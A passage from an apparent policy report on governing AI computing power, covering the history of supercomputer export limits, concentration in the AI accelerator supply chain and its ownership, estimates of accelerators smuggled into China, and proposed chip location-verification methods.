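Officials justified each increase by saying that faster computers had become "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO told Congress in 2000 that neither term had a clear definition or appeared in any law or regulation. This left officials a lot of room for judgement, as the last increase shows.

In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to ask for a higher limit. Defense officials recalled industry representatives telling them that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The government named ten companies it said would make them. When GAO contacted the companies, only one, Unisys, was making them. The others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans, because there was little software for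 such powerful servers and few customers. A market-research firm found that nobody had shipped one in the first quarter of 2002. The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast with its own study, but senior officials said it lacked the resources.

The limit of 28,000 in August 2000 was just above the rating of an eight-processor computer, and the later limit of 190,000 matched the rating of one with 32. The additional processors account for a factor of four in the increase, and faster processors for a factor of only about 1.8. So most of the increase came from a premature decision to treat a bigger type of computer as ordinary.

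The increase looks more reasonable when compared with the growth of clusters. If the 70,000 MTOPS clusters of May 1999 had improved only as fast as their chips, doubling every 18 to 24 months, they would have reached about 175,000 to 240,000 MTOPS by January 2002. A limit of 190,000 was therefore about right if a home-made cluster counted as a substitute for a supercomputer, and much too high if it didn't. The State Department later defended the increase on these grounds, but the government's report to Congress had relied on the servers.

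Little money was at stake. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. The government turned down one application, and six of the approved sales were to China. Japan sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year, so American companies were not losing orders there to their main rival. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that replaced CoCom, still had a lower limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Industry probably wanted to avoid delays and gain a place in the future Chinese market, which its representatives had described as the one that mattered in the long term.

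Congress was less willing than the president to end the limits. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending them, but the 1997 law required them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law. The law also required the president to explain how each increase would affect national security, but these explanations were thin. The one for August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 military uses known to run at up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials said the 2002 limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

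On this evidence, technology accounts for most of the relaxation up to 2000, because the limit rose more slowly than chips improved and clusters had already passed it. Commercial pressure explains more of the later changes, especially the timing of the 2002 increase and the weak case for it. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the sales that made computers difficult to track also created an industry with a strong interest in selling more.

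In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which measure trillions of high-precision calculations a second. The old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was very roughly a fifth of a teraflop, while IBM's fastest computer in January 2005 ran at 92 teraflops. Machines hundreds of times faster than the limit were so large and so few that a government could still keep track of them. But according to the Defense Department's figures, computers at or below that limit could meet 98 per cent of its military computing needs, so most of the work that had justified the limits could be done on machines that no one could control.

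## Who makes and who owns AI accelerators

Export limits on supercomputers weakened because anyone could buy ordinary microprocessors and wire them together. Accelerators now also sell by the million, but one company manufactures nearly all of them, and five companies own most of the computing power they provide.

### From design to server

An accelerator begins as a design, a set of computer files that specify where every transistor and wire will go. Five companies design most of the world's supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. The four American companies own no factories for these chips. They send their files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips for others to sell.

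TSMC builds the chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, and uses chemicals to add or remove material where the light fell. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. This light has about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in older machines, so it can print much finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Each one weighs about 165 tons, and the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

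Accelerators are unusually hard to make because they are so big. The processor in an H100 covers about eight square centimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. The yield formula that helps explain the failures of Soviet factories, Y = e^(−AD), also applies to TSMC. If a factory leaves one fatal defect in every ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of one-square-centimetre phone chips will work, but only 45 per cent of chips the size of an H100. At three defects per ten square centimetres, the figures fall to 74 and 9 per cent. Designers rescue many faulty chips by switching off the damaged cores, but a factory that makes phone chips at a profit could still lose money on accelerators.

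The processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips right beside the processor, with many short vertical connections. An H100 has room for six stacks, and most versions use five, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

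The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them with the processor on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. This step is called advanced packaging. Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn then put the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, often with eight accelerators each.

The slowest production step limits how fast output can grow, and that step keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* shows that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and by the end of 2025 the main bottleneck was probably HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, AI chips were keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

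The table summarises the chain. Nvidia's share comes from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and TSMC's from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which reports estimates by the market-research firm TrendForce.

| Step | Serious suppliers | Position of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | Nvidia: 65.5% of computing power shipped, last quarter of 2025 |
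| EUV machines | 1 | ASML: 100% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 3 | TSMC: nearly all accelerators; 72.5% of all foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| HBM | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together: most of the supply |
| Advanced packaging | 1 main supplier | TSMC: most accelerators |
| Server assembly | A dozen or so | Foxconn is the largest of several big firms |

TSMC's 72.5 per cent share of the foundry market understates its hold on accelerators, because that market covers chips of every kind, including cheap ones. Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The small gap between them is weak evidence about accelerators, because SMIC's growth that quarter came largely from chips for personal computers, supporting chips for AI servers, and a type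 of memory that was in short supply.

### How the factories became so few

In 1980 more than 160 companies sold semiconductors. Around 2000, about two dozen could still manufacture chips with the smallest features of the day. Now only three can: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Intel has mostly made chips for itself.

The main reason is the cost of a factory. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years. The actual increase was a little slower, from roughly $2 billion for a leading plant around 2000 to close to $20 billion around 2020. World chip sales only a little more than doubled over the same period, from about $200 billion a year to about $440 billion, so a year's sales equalled the cost of about 100 leading plants in 2000 and about 22 in 2020.

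On that basis alone, the number of manufacturers should have fallen four- to fivefold, but it fell about eightfold. Manufacturers also have to pay for the research behind each new process, and that research became much more expensive too. Engineers improve yields by studying the defects in what they have already made, so the company with the largest output learns fastest.

Most of the companies that dropped out did so deliberately. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 as a foundry called GlobalFoundries. IBM, whose researchers had done much to develop MOS memory, paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped trying to keep pace with the leaders. It and dozens of other companies still make chips with larger features, which cars and household appliances need in great numbers, so the ability to make ordinary MOSFETs is still widespread.

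Leaving manufacturing was easier because TSMC, founded in 1987, had shown that a foundry could be profitable without selling chips of its own. A company could close its factory and stay in the chip business, and a start-up no longer needed a factory. The number of companies designing advanced chips could therefore grow while the number making them shrank.

Shrinking the transistor both spread the MOSFET and concentrated its manufacture. Smaller transistors were cheaper, so engineers put them into more products, but each round of shrinking needed a more expensive plant, which only a company with enormous sales could pay for. A forecaster in 1980 who expected use, ownership and manufacture all to keep spreading would have been right about use and ownership but wrong about leading-edge manufacture.

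The most important difference between accelerators today and the MOS transistor in the 1970s, the period their sales growth most resembles, is the number of manufacturers. Dozens of companies on three continents could make MOS chips when sales took off, whereas accelerator sales have taken off with one company making nearly all the chips. A government that wanted to slow the supply of accelerators would need the cooperation of Taiwan, or perhaps only of the Netherlands, where the only supplier of EUV machines is based and sells to all three leading manufacturers.

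TSMC is now building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. This gives more governments a plant on their own soil, but it doesn't add a supplier. A new way of making chips without giant plants would add suppliers. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks such a method is unlikely in the near term because new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

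### More designers, the same factories

Nvidia does have real competitors. Comparing them requires a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak operations per second / H100's peak operations per second)

Both peaks are for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for much AI work. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

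In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.96 million H100-equivalents. Google received 976,000, while AMD shipped 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, delivered about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs above 90 per cent in 2024. That category excludes TPUs and Amazon's chips, so comparing the figure with Nvidia's share of all AI accelerators would exaggerate the company's decline. A better sign of change is that Google is no longer keeping all its TPUs. The AI company Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

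The four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, depend on the same suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that together they used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, so when one gets more, the others mostly get less. If TSMC stopped production, all four would run out of new chips together. Huawei would not, because it uses a separate chain of suppliers. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

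The number of designers therefore hardly matters to a government that wants to control total supply. It matters more to one that wants to decide which customers get accelerators. Each extra designer gives that government more sales staff and dealers to supervise, and more chips to compare with the legal limits. If governments wanted security features inside the chips, each designer would have to add them separately. A buyer whom Nvidia refused could also try AMD, although the same American export rules bind both companies. In the 1970s, by contrast, a second source usually had its own factory, often in another country.

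The same four companies took only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers, on which processors are made. Phones and computers use most of the rest, so their buyers still pay for most of TSMC's leading-edge plants, much as sales of personal computers once paid for the microprocessors in supercomputers. If demand for accelerators keeps growing, their designers can outbid phone makers for existing wafer capacity, but the industry has to build new capacity for HBM and advanced packaging.

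This makes HBM and packaging attractive targets for controls. HBM resembles the custom supercomputer parts that Goodman and colleagues thought easier to control than standard ones. Three companies make most of it, and limits on who may buy it would inconvenience few people outside the AI industry, whereas limits on advanced wafers would affect every phone company in the world.

A second foundry would change the market more than a sixth or seventh chip designer would. TSMC's order book is full, which gives designers a reason to look elsewhere, and in 2025 Tesla agreed to have Samsung make its next AI chip under a $16.5 billion contract. If others follow, TSMC will have less power over the market. But Samsung and Intel also buy their EUV machines from ASML, so a government with influence over ASML would keep most of that influence.

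### More computing power, much the same owners

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because a data centre takes weeks or months to install what it receives. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. That gives

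doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

If this trend continued from the last quarter of 2025, when the five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, they would have shipped another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026. The total would then have passed 40 million by the end of September.

Much of the growth in total computing power comes from better chips, with performance per chip rising about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that rate held while total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips sold also grew only about 1.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every 19 months. Sales of MOS chips rose a hundredfold between 1969 and 1975, more than doubling every year. Accelerator sales are therefore growing more slowly than MOS chip sales did, even though the accelerators' combined computing power is growing faster.

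The price of Nvidia's flagship accelerator has also risen, from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, whereas the average MOS chip became much cheaper in the early 1970s. The 2022 accelerator did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the 2016 one. But Nvidia has used this progress to make more capable chips for customers who were already rich, rather than chips that more people could afford, as the MOS industry did with much of its progress. By the price test in the 1995 Stanford study, leading accelerators are becoming less likely to spread.

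Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, most of it in TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the four largest American owners.

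The share of chips held by everyone outside the five companies fell, but the number they held grew about sixfold in less than two years. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of March 2024, of which everyone outside the five had 37 per cent, or a little over 900,000. At the end of 2025 they had 29 per cent of 20 million, or 5.8 million. For a regulator worried about someone outside the big companies having enough chips for a dangerous training run, the growth in number matters more than the fall in share.

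Many of these outsiders are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that buy accelerators to rent them out. Because of renting, the owner of an accelerator is often not its user, and the best-known AI developers own very little hardware. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, mainly in data centres belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, one of its direct competitors. The five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total. The rest went to smaller AI companies and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

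According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data, 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, and around 18 per cent in all other countries combined. China's share is higher here than in the ownership estimate, partly because that estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

Governments are also buying AI accelerators, but far fewer than the big companies. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 1,456 H100s in France's public Jean Zay supercomputer, 1,328 in an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo, 1,528 of Nvidia's related GH200 chips in a Swedish machine and 320 H100s at Singapore's national centre. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

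In November 2025 the US government allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Deals like these put large numbers of accelerators under new owners, but unlike people buying pocket calculators in 1975, the companies needed US permission.

### Four claims about controlling computing power

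*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. An AI developer needs computing power, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy published data or algorithms at almost no cost, and the US government's failure to hold back the RSA encryption method in the 1970s shows how hard it is to stop such copying. Two people can't use the same chip capacity at once, however. Sastry and co-authors argue that computing power is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few companies make the hardware. They wrote in early 2024, when the world had about an eighth as much AI computing power as at the end of 2025.

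The argument that large AI clusters can be detected is based on their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building and a grid connection. The biggest sites have become even harder to hide. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By June 2025, it had reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

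Smaller sites are harder to find. The largest site in 2025 had only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and in early 2026 Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered a minority of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is known about China's computing infrastructure. A site with 10,000 modern accelerators might draw 20 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is no more than many factories use. The electricity the best chips need for the same work halves about every 2.7 years, so a cluster of any given computing power will become easier to hide. Sastry and co-authors also accept that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is running, a point GAO made about supercomputers.

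Excludability means that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. This clearly holds for rented chips. If Microsoft and its other suppliers cut OpenAI off, OpenAI would have almost nothing to run its models on. But the power to exclude belongs to the cloud companies, and a government has it only if the law lets it give them orders. For example, Chinese companies can rent accelerators in other countries. Cloud companies could easily prevent this, but they often have no reason to. The power to exclude is much weaker once a chip has been sold and shipped. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

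Computing power is also hard to measure. Chipmakers don't publish full sales figures, and for most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. Deciding what to count is a more serious problem. The H100-equivalent, like MTOPS in the old supercomputer limits, reflects only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the connections between chips.

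These omissions already matter. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, with slow arithmetic to satisfy American export rules. Epoch AI counts it as about 15 per cent of an H100, but it has more memory than an H100 and can read from it faster. Memory speed is often what matters most for running a finished model, rather than training one. Across the industry, peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Epoch AI's new measure of how much work the chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed more than half of the growth in the new measure. The H100-equivalent count still works well for comparing owners with similar chips, and it is far better than counting transistors.

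The concentration of suppliers has held up best since 2024. TSMC's share of the foundry market is at a record, ASML still has no competitor in EUV, and HBM still comes almost entirely from three companies. Concentration also makes the other three properties more useful. A government that can't find every accelerator can still ask TSMC how many it packaged and who received them. Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, and recommends acting before the supply chain spreads out.

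Rapid growth would help such a scheme. If the world's total AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a government that began recording every new accelerator now would have records for 60 per cent of it after one year and 84 per cent after two. The older chips would also become less important. For leading designs since 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

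However, more than 40 million H100-equivalents would already be in use without such records, enough for 400 clusters the size of Colossus 1 when it opened. Most belong to large companies that could report them if a law required it. The accelerators that matter most for control are among the rest. Old chips will also still run after they no longer suit the leading developers.

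## AI chips smuggled into China and the attempts to track them

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best accelerators out of China. Conditions for controlling these chips are close to ideal, because one company makes nearly all of them and four American companies design most of them. Even so, smugglers have moved several hundred thousand into China, according to the best available estimates.

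Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that two features of the trade help smugglers. First, factories outside the United States make the chips, so most of the trade is beyond the reach of American police. Second, although supply is concentrated at the factory, a chip may change hands several times before anyone installs it, for instance from a server maker to a distributor to a reseller, and it could be diverted at each sale.

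### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. BIS (2023) explained that they were meant to stop China using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces and improve its surveillance. The rules set a limit of 4,800 on a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = T × W

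Here T is the maximum number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Like the MTOPS rating of the 1990s, TPP can be calculated from a specification sheet and doesn't account for memory.

At first the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This makes it harder to get around the limit by combining many small chips, as people had done with computer clusters to get around the MTOPS limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which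 a second tier of restrictions would have applied.

Mass-market products were already close to the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, went on sale in the same month as the first rules and has a TPP of about 5,300. By the method of the 1995 Stanford study, a limit of 4,800 was therefore near the lowest that a government could enforce, although gaming cards have less memory than accelerators and slower connections to one another.

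American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the government began requiring licences for the H20. By then China had bought almost $18 billion worth of the chips. The government relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

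In January 2026 BIS began deciding case by case whether to license sales of the H200 to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without weakening China's drive to replace American chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that by late November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips were already in China.

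In the 1990s, officials loosened the rules by raising the limit, which exempted every computer below the new number. The H200 decision kept the 4,800 limit but allowed exceptions to it. BIS can therefore refuse the next application, but each sale now depends on politics at the time.

The latest change concerns renting. A Chinese company could not legally buy the best accelerators, but it could generally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. Dividing by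 the H100's rating gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

which is far fewer than training an advanced model takes. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for some other purpose and later used for Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence whoever their customers are, though American-owned companies there are exempt. The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

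*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China.

### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every total comes from a model. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the first widely used model in a working paper released by the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025). They multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some handling a few chips a month and others thousands a year. The paper's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, but the CNAS summary gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

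Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers both 2024 and 2025 and approaches the total from two sides. The resale side follows the CNAS method. The diversion side starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate sales, then adjusts for false reports and for smuggling that nobody detected:

chips smuggled ≈ reported chips that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

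The share of smuggled chips that is detected is mostly a guess. Epoch AI puts it between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent that partly reflects detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate of smuggled chips varies eightfold across that range. The two sides of the estimate have medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined median is about 660,000.

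Aqib Zakaria made the middle estimate in the table for the newsletter ChinaTalk by projecting the CNAS figure into 2025. The modellers thought each range in brackets was 90 per cent likely to contain the true number.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | same as CNAS | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
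| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, which makes their agreement weaker support. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took half of its method from it.

In October 2026 CSET quoted an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in those two years, but didn't name its source. The source is almost certainly Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is closer, but it is in H100-equivalents, while CSET's figure is in chips.

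By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. The Chinese share is much less certain. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of its total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and well over half at the high end.

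These figures suggest that the controls made accelerators scarcer in China but did not come close to shutting them out. By the median estimate, smuggling increased China's computing power by about half. Even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 9 per cent of the world total, whereas Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had consistently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Some of that drop reflects the enormous growth of American spending, and some reflects China's own limits on imports.

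### What prosecutors have alleged

The reported cases involve about 157,000 chips, and two of the cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power. In the largest, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this case involved about 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there, in April and May 2025.

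The records that Epoch AI lists include no charges in the other large case. According to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Proven cases involve far fewer chips. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, less than half a per cent of the estimated total. The number of court cases is therefore a poor guide to the amount of smuggling, as it was for supercomputers in the 1990s, when only two diversions came to light in any detail.

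Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 accelerators at about $31,000 each, the price per chip in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but bookkeeping differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

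Nvidia has played down the problem, saying that building large data centres from smuggled chips makes no technical or economic sense. If the allegations in the Supermicro indictment are true, the quantities involved are evidence against that claim. Even chips scattered among many small buyers would be useful for running trained models.

### How a chip can show where it is

BIS has few people to look for missing chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as so limited that a crackdown on smuggling has been almost impossible. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts a Reuters report from that year that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky. A tracker in a crate can help catch one shipment, but it can't show where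 the chips go once someone unpacks them.

Location verification would use the chips themselves. The version that most proposals favour works by timing. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

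d ≤ 200 × t / 2

where d is in kilometres and t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The south coast of Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so that chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. Slow equipment or a deliberate delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive sooner.

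Real networks take indirect routes and add delays, which makes the location estimate less accurate. The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips*, based on interviews with academic specialists, gives a median error of under 100 kilometres, which is accurate enough to tell most countries apart. CSET estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and a site in Vietnam just across the border would be hard to distinguish from one in China.

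IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that the method, using software alone, would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and inspectors did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the method did in any of them.

CSET also considered video inspections, chips sent in by post, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer location from the networks a chip connects to. It wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only timing and physical inspection now meet all four criteria. It recommends relying mainly on timing, with some inspections to follow up suspicious results. In Feldgoise's account, timing would bring modest benefits. It would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money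 defeating it, but nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

The check also depends on the key staying secret, and someone with a chip in hand might be able to extract it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

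Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timing reveals little about chips that nobody has plugged in yet. A chip that has never responded to a timing check could be in a warehouse in Johor or a data centre in Shanghai. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The remote-access rule depends on who is using a chip, so BIS will have to enforce it through cloud companies' customer records.

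### Nvidia's requirement and the bill in Congress

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. The software lets customers check the identity and location of their GPUs and show the results to BIS. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is about as many as xAI's Colossus 1 contained in September 2024, and a very small fraction of the GPUs Nvidia has sold.

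Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that chips send about themselves, and it appears closer to the inventory software that CSET found insufficiently secure than to an independent timing check. It would still give an auditor a list of serial numbers to compare with the machines in the building, which would have been useful at Megaspeed.

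The announcement came while Congress was considering whether to make tracking compulsory, three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require that exported accelerators have a means of detecting diversion. A single method, such as timing checks or periodic inspections, would be enough.

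Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. But governments may refuse surprise visits, as the Clinton administration expected they would for supercomputers.

The chip industry has mainly argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the story, says that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia later decided to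 require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, although that software is less demanding than a timing check.

In early December the bill was not yet law, and negotiators were deciding whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico.

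### Why nobody could do this with MOS chips

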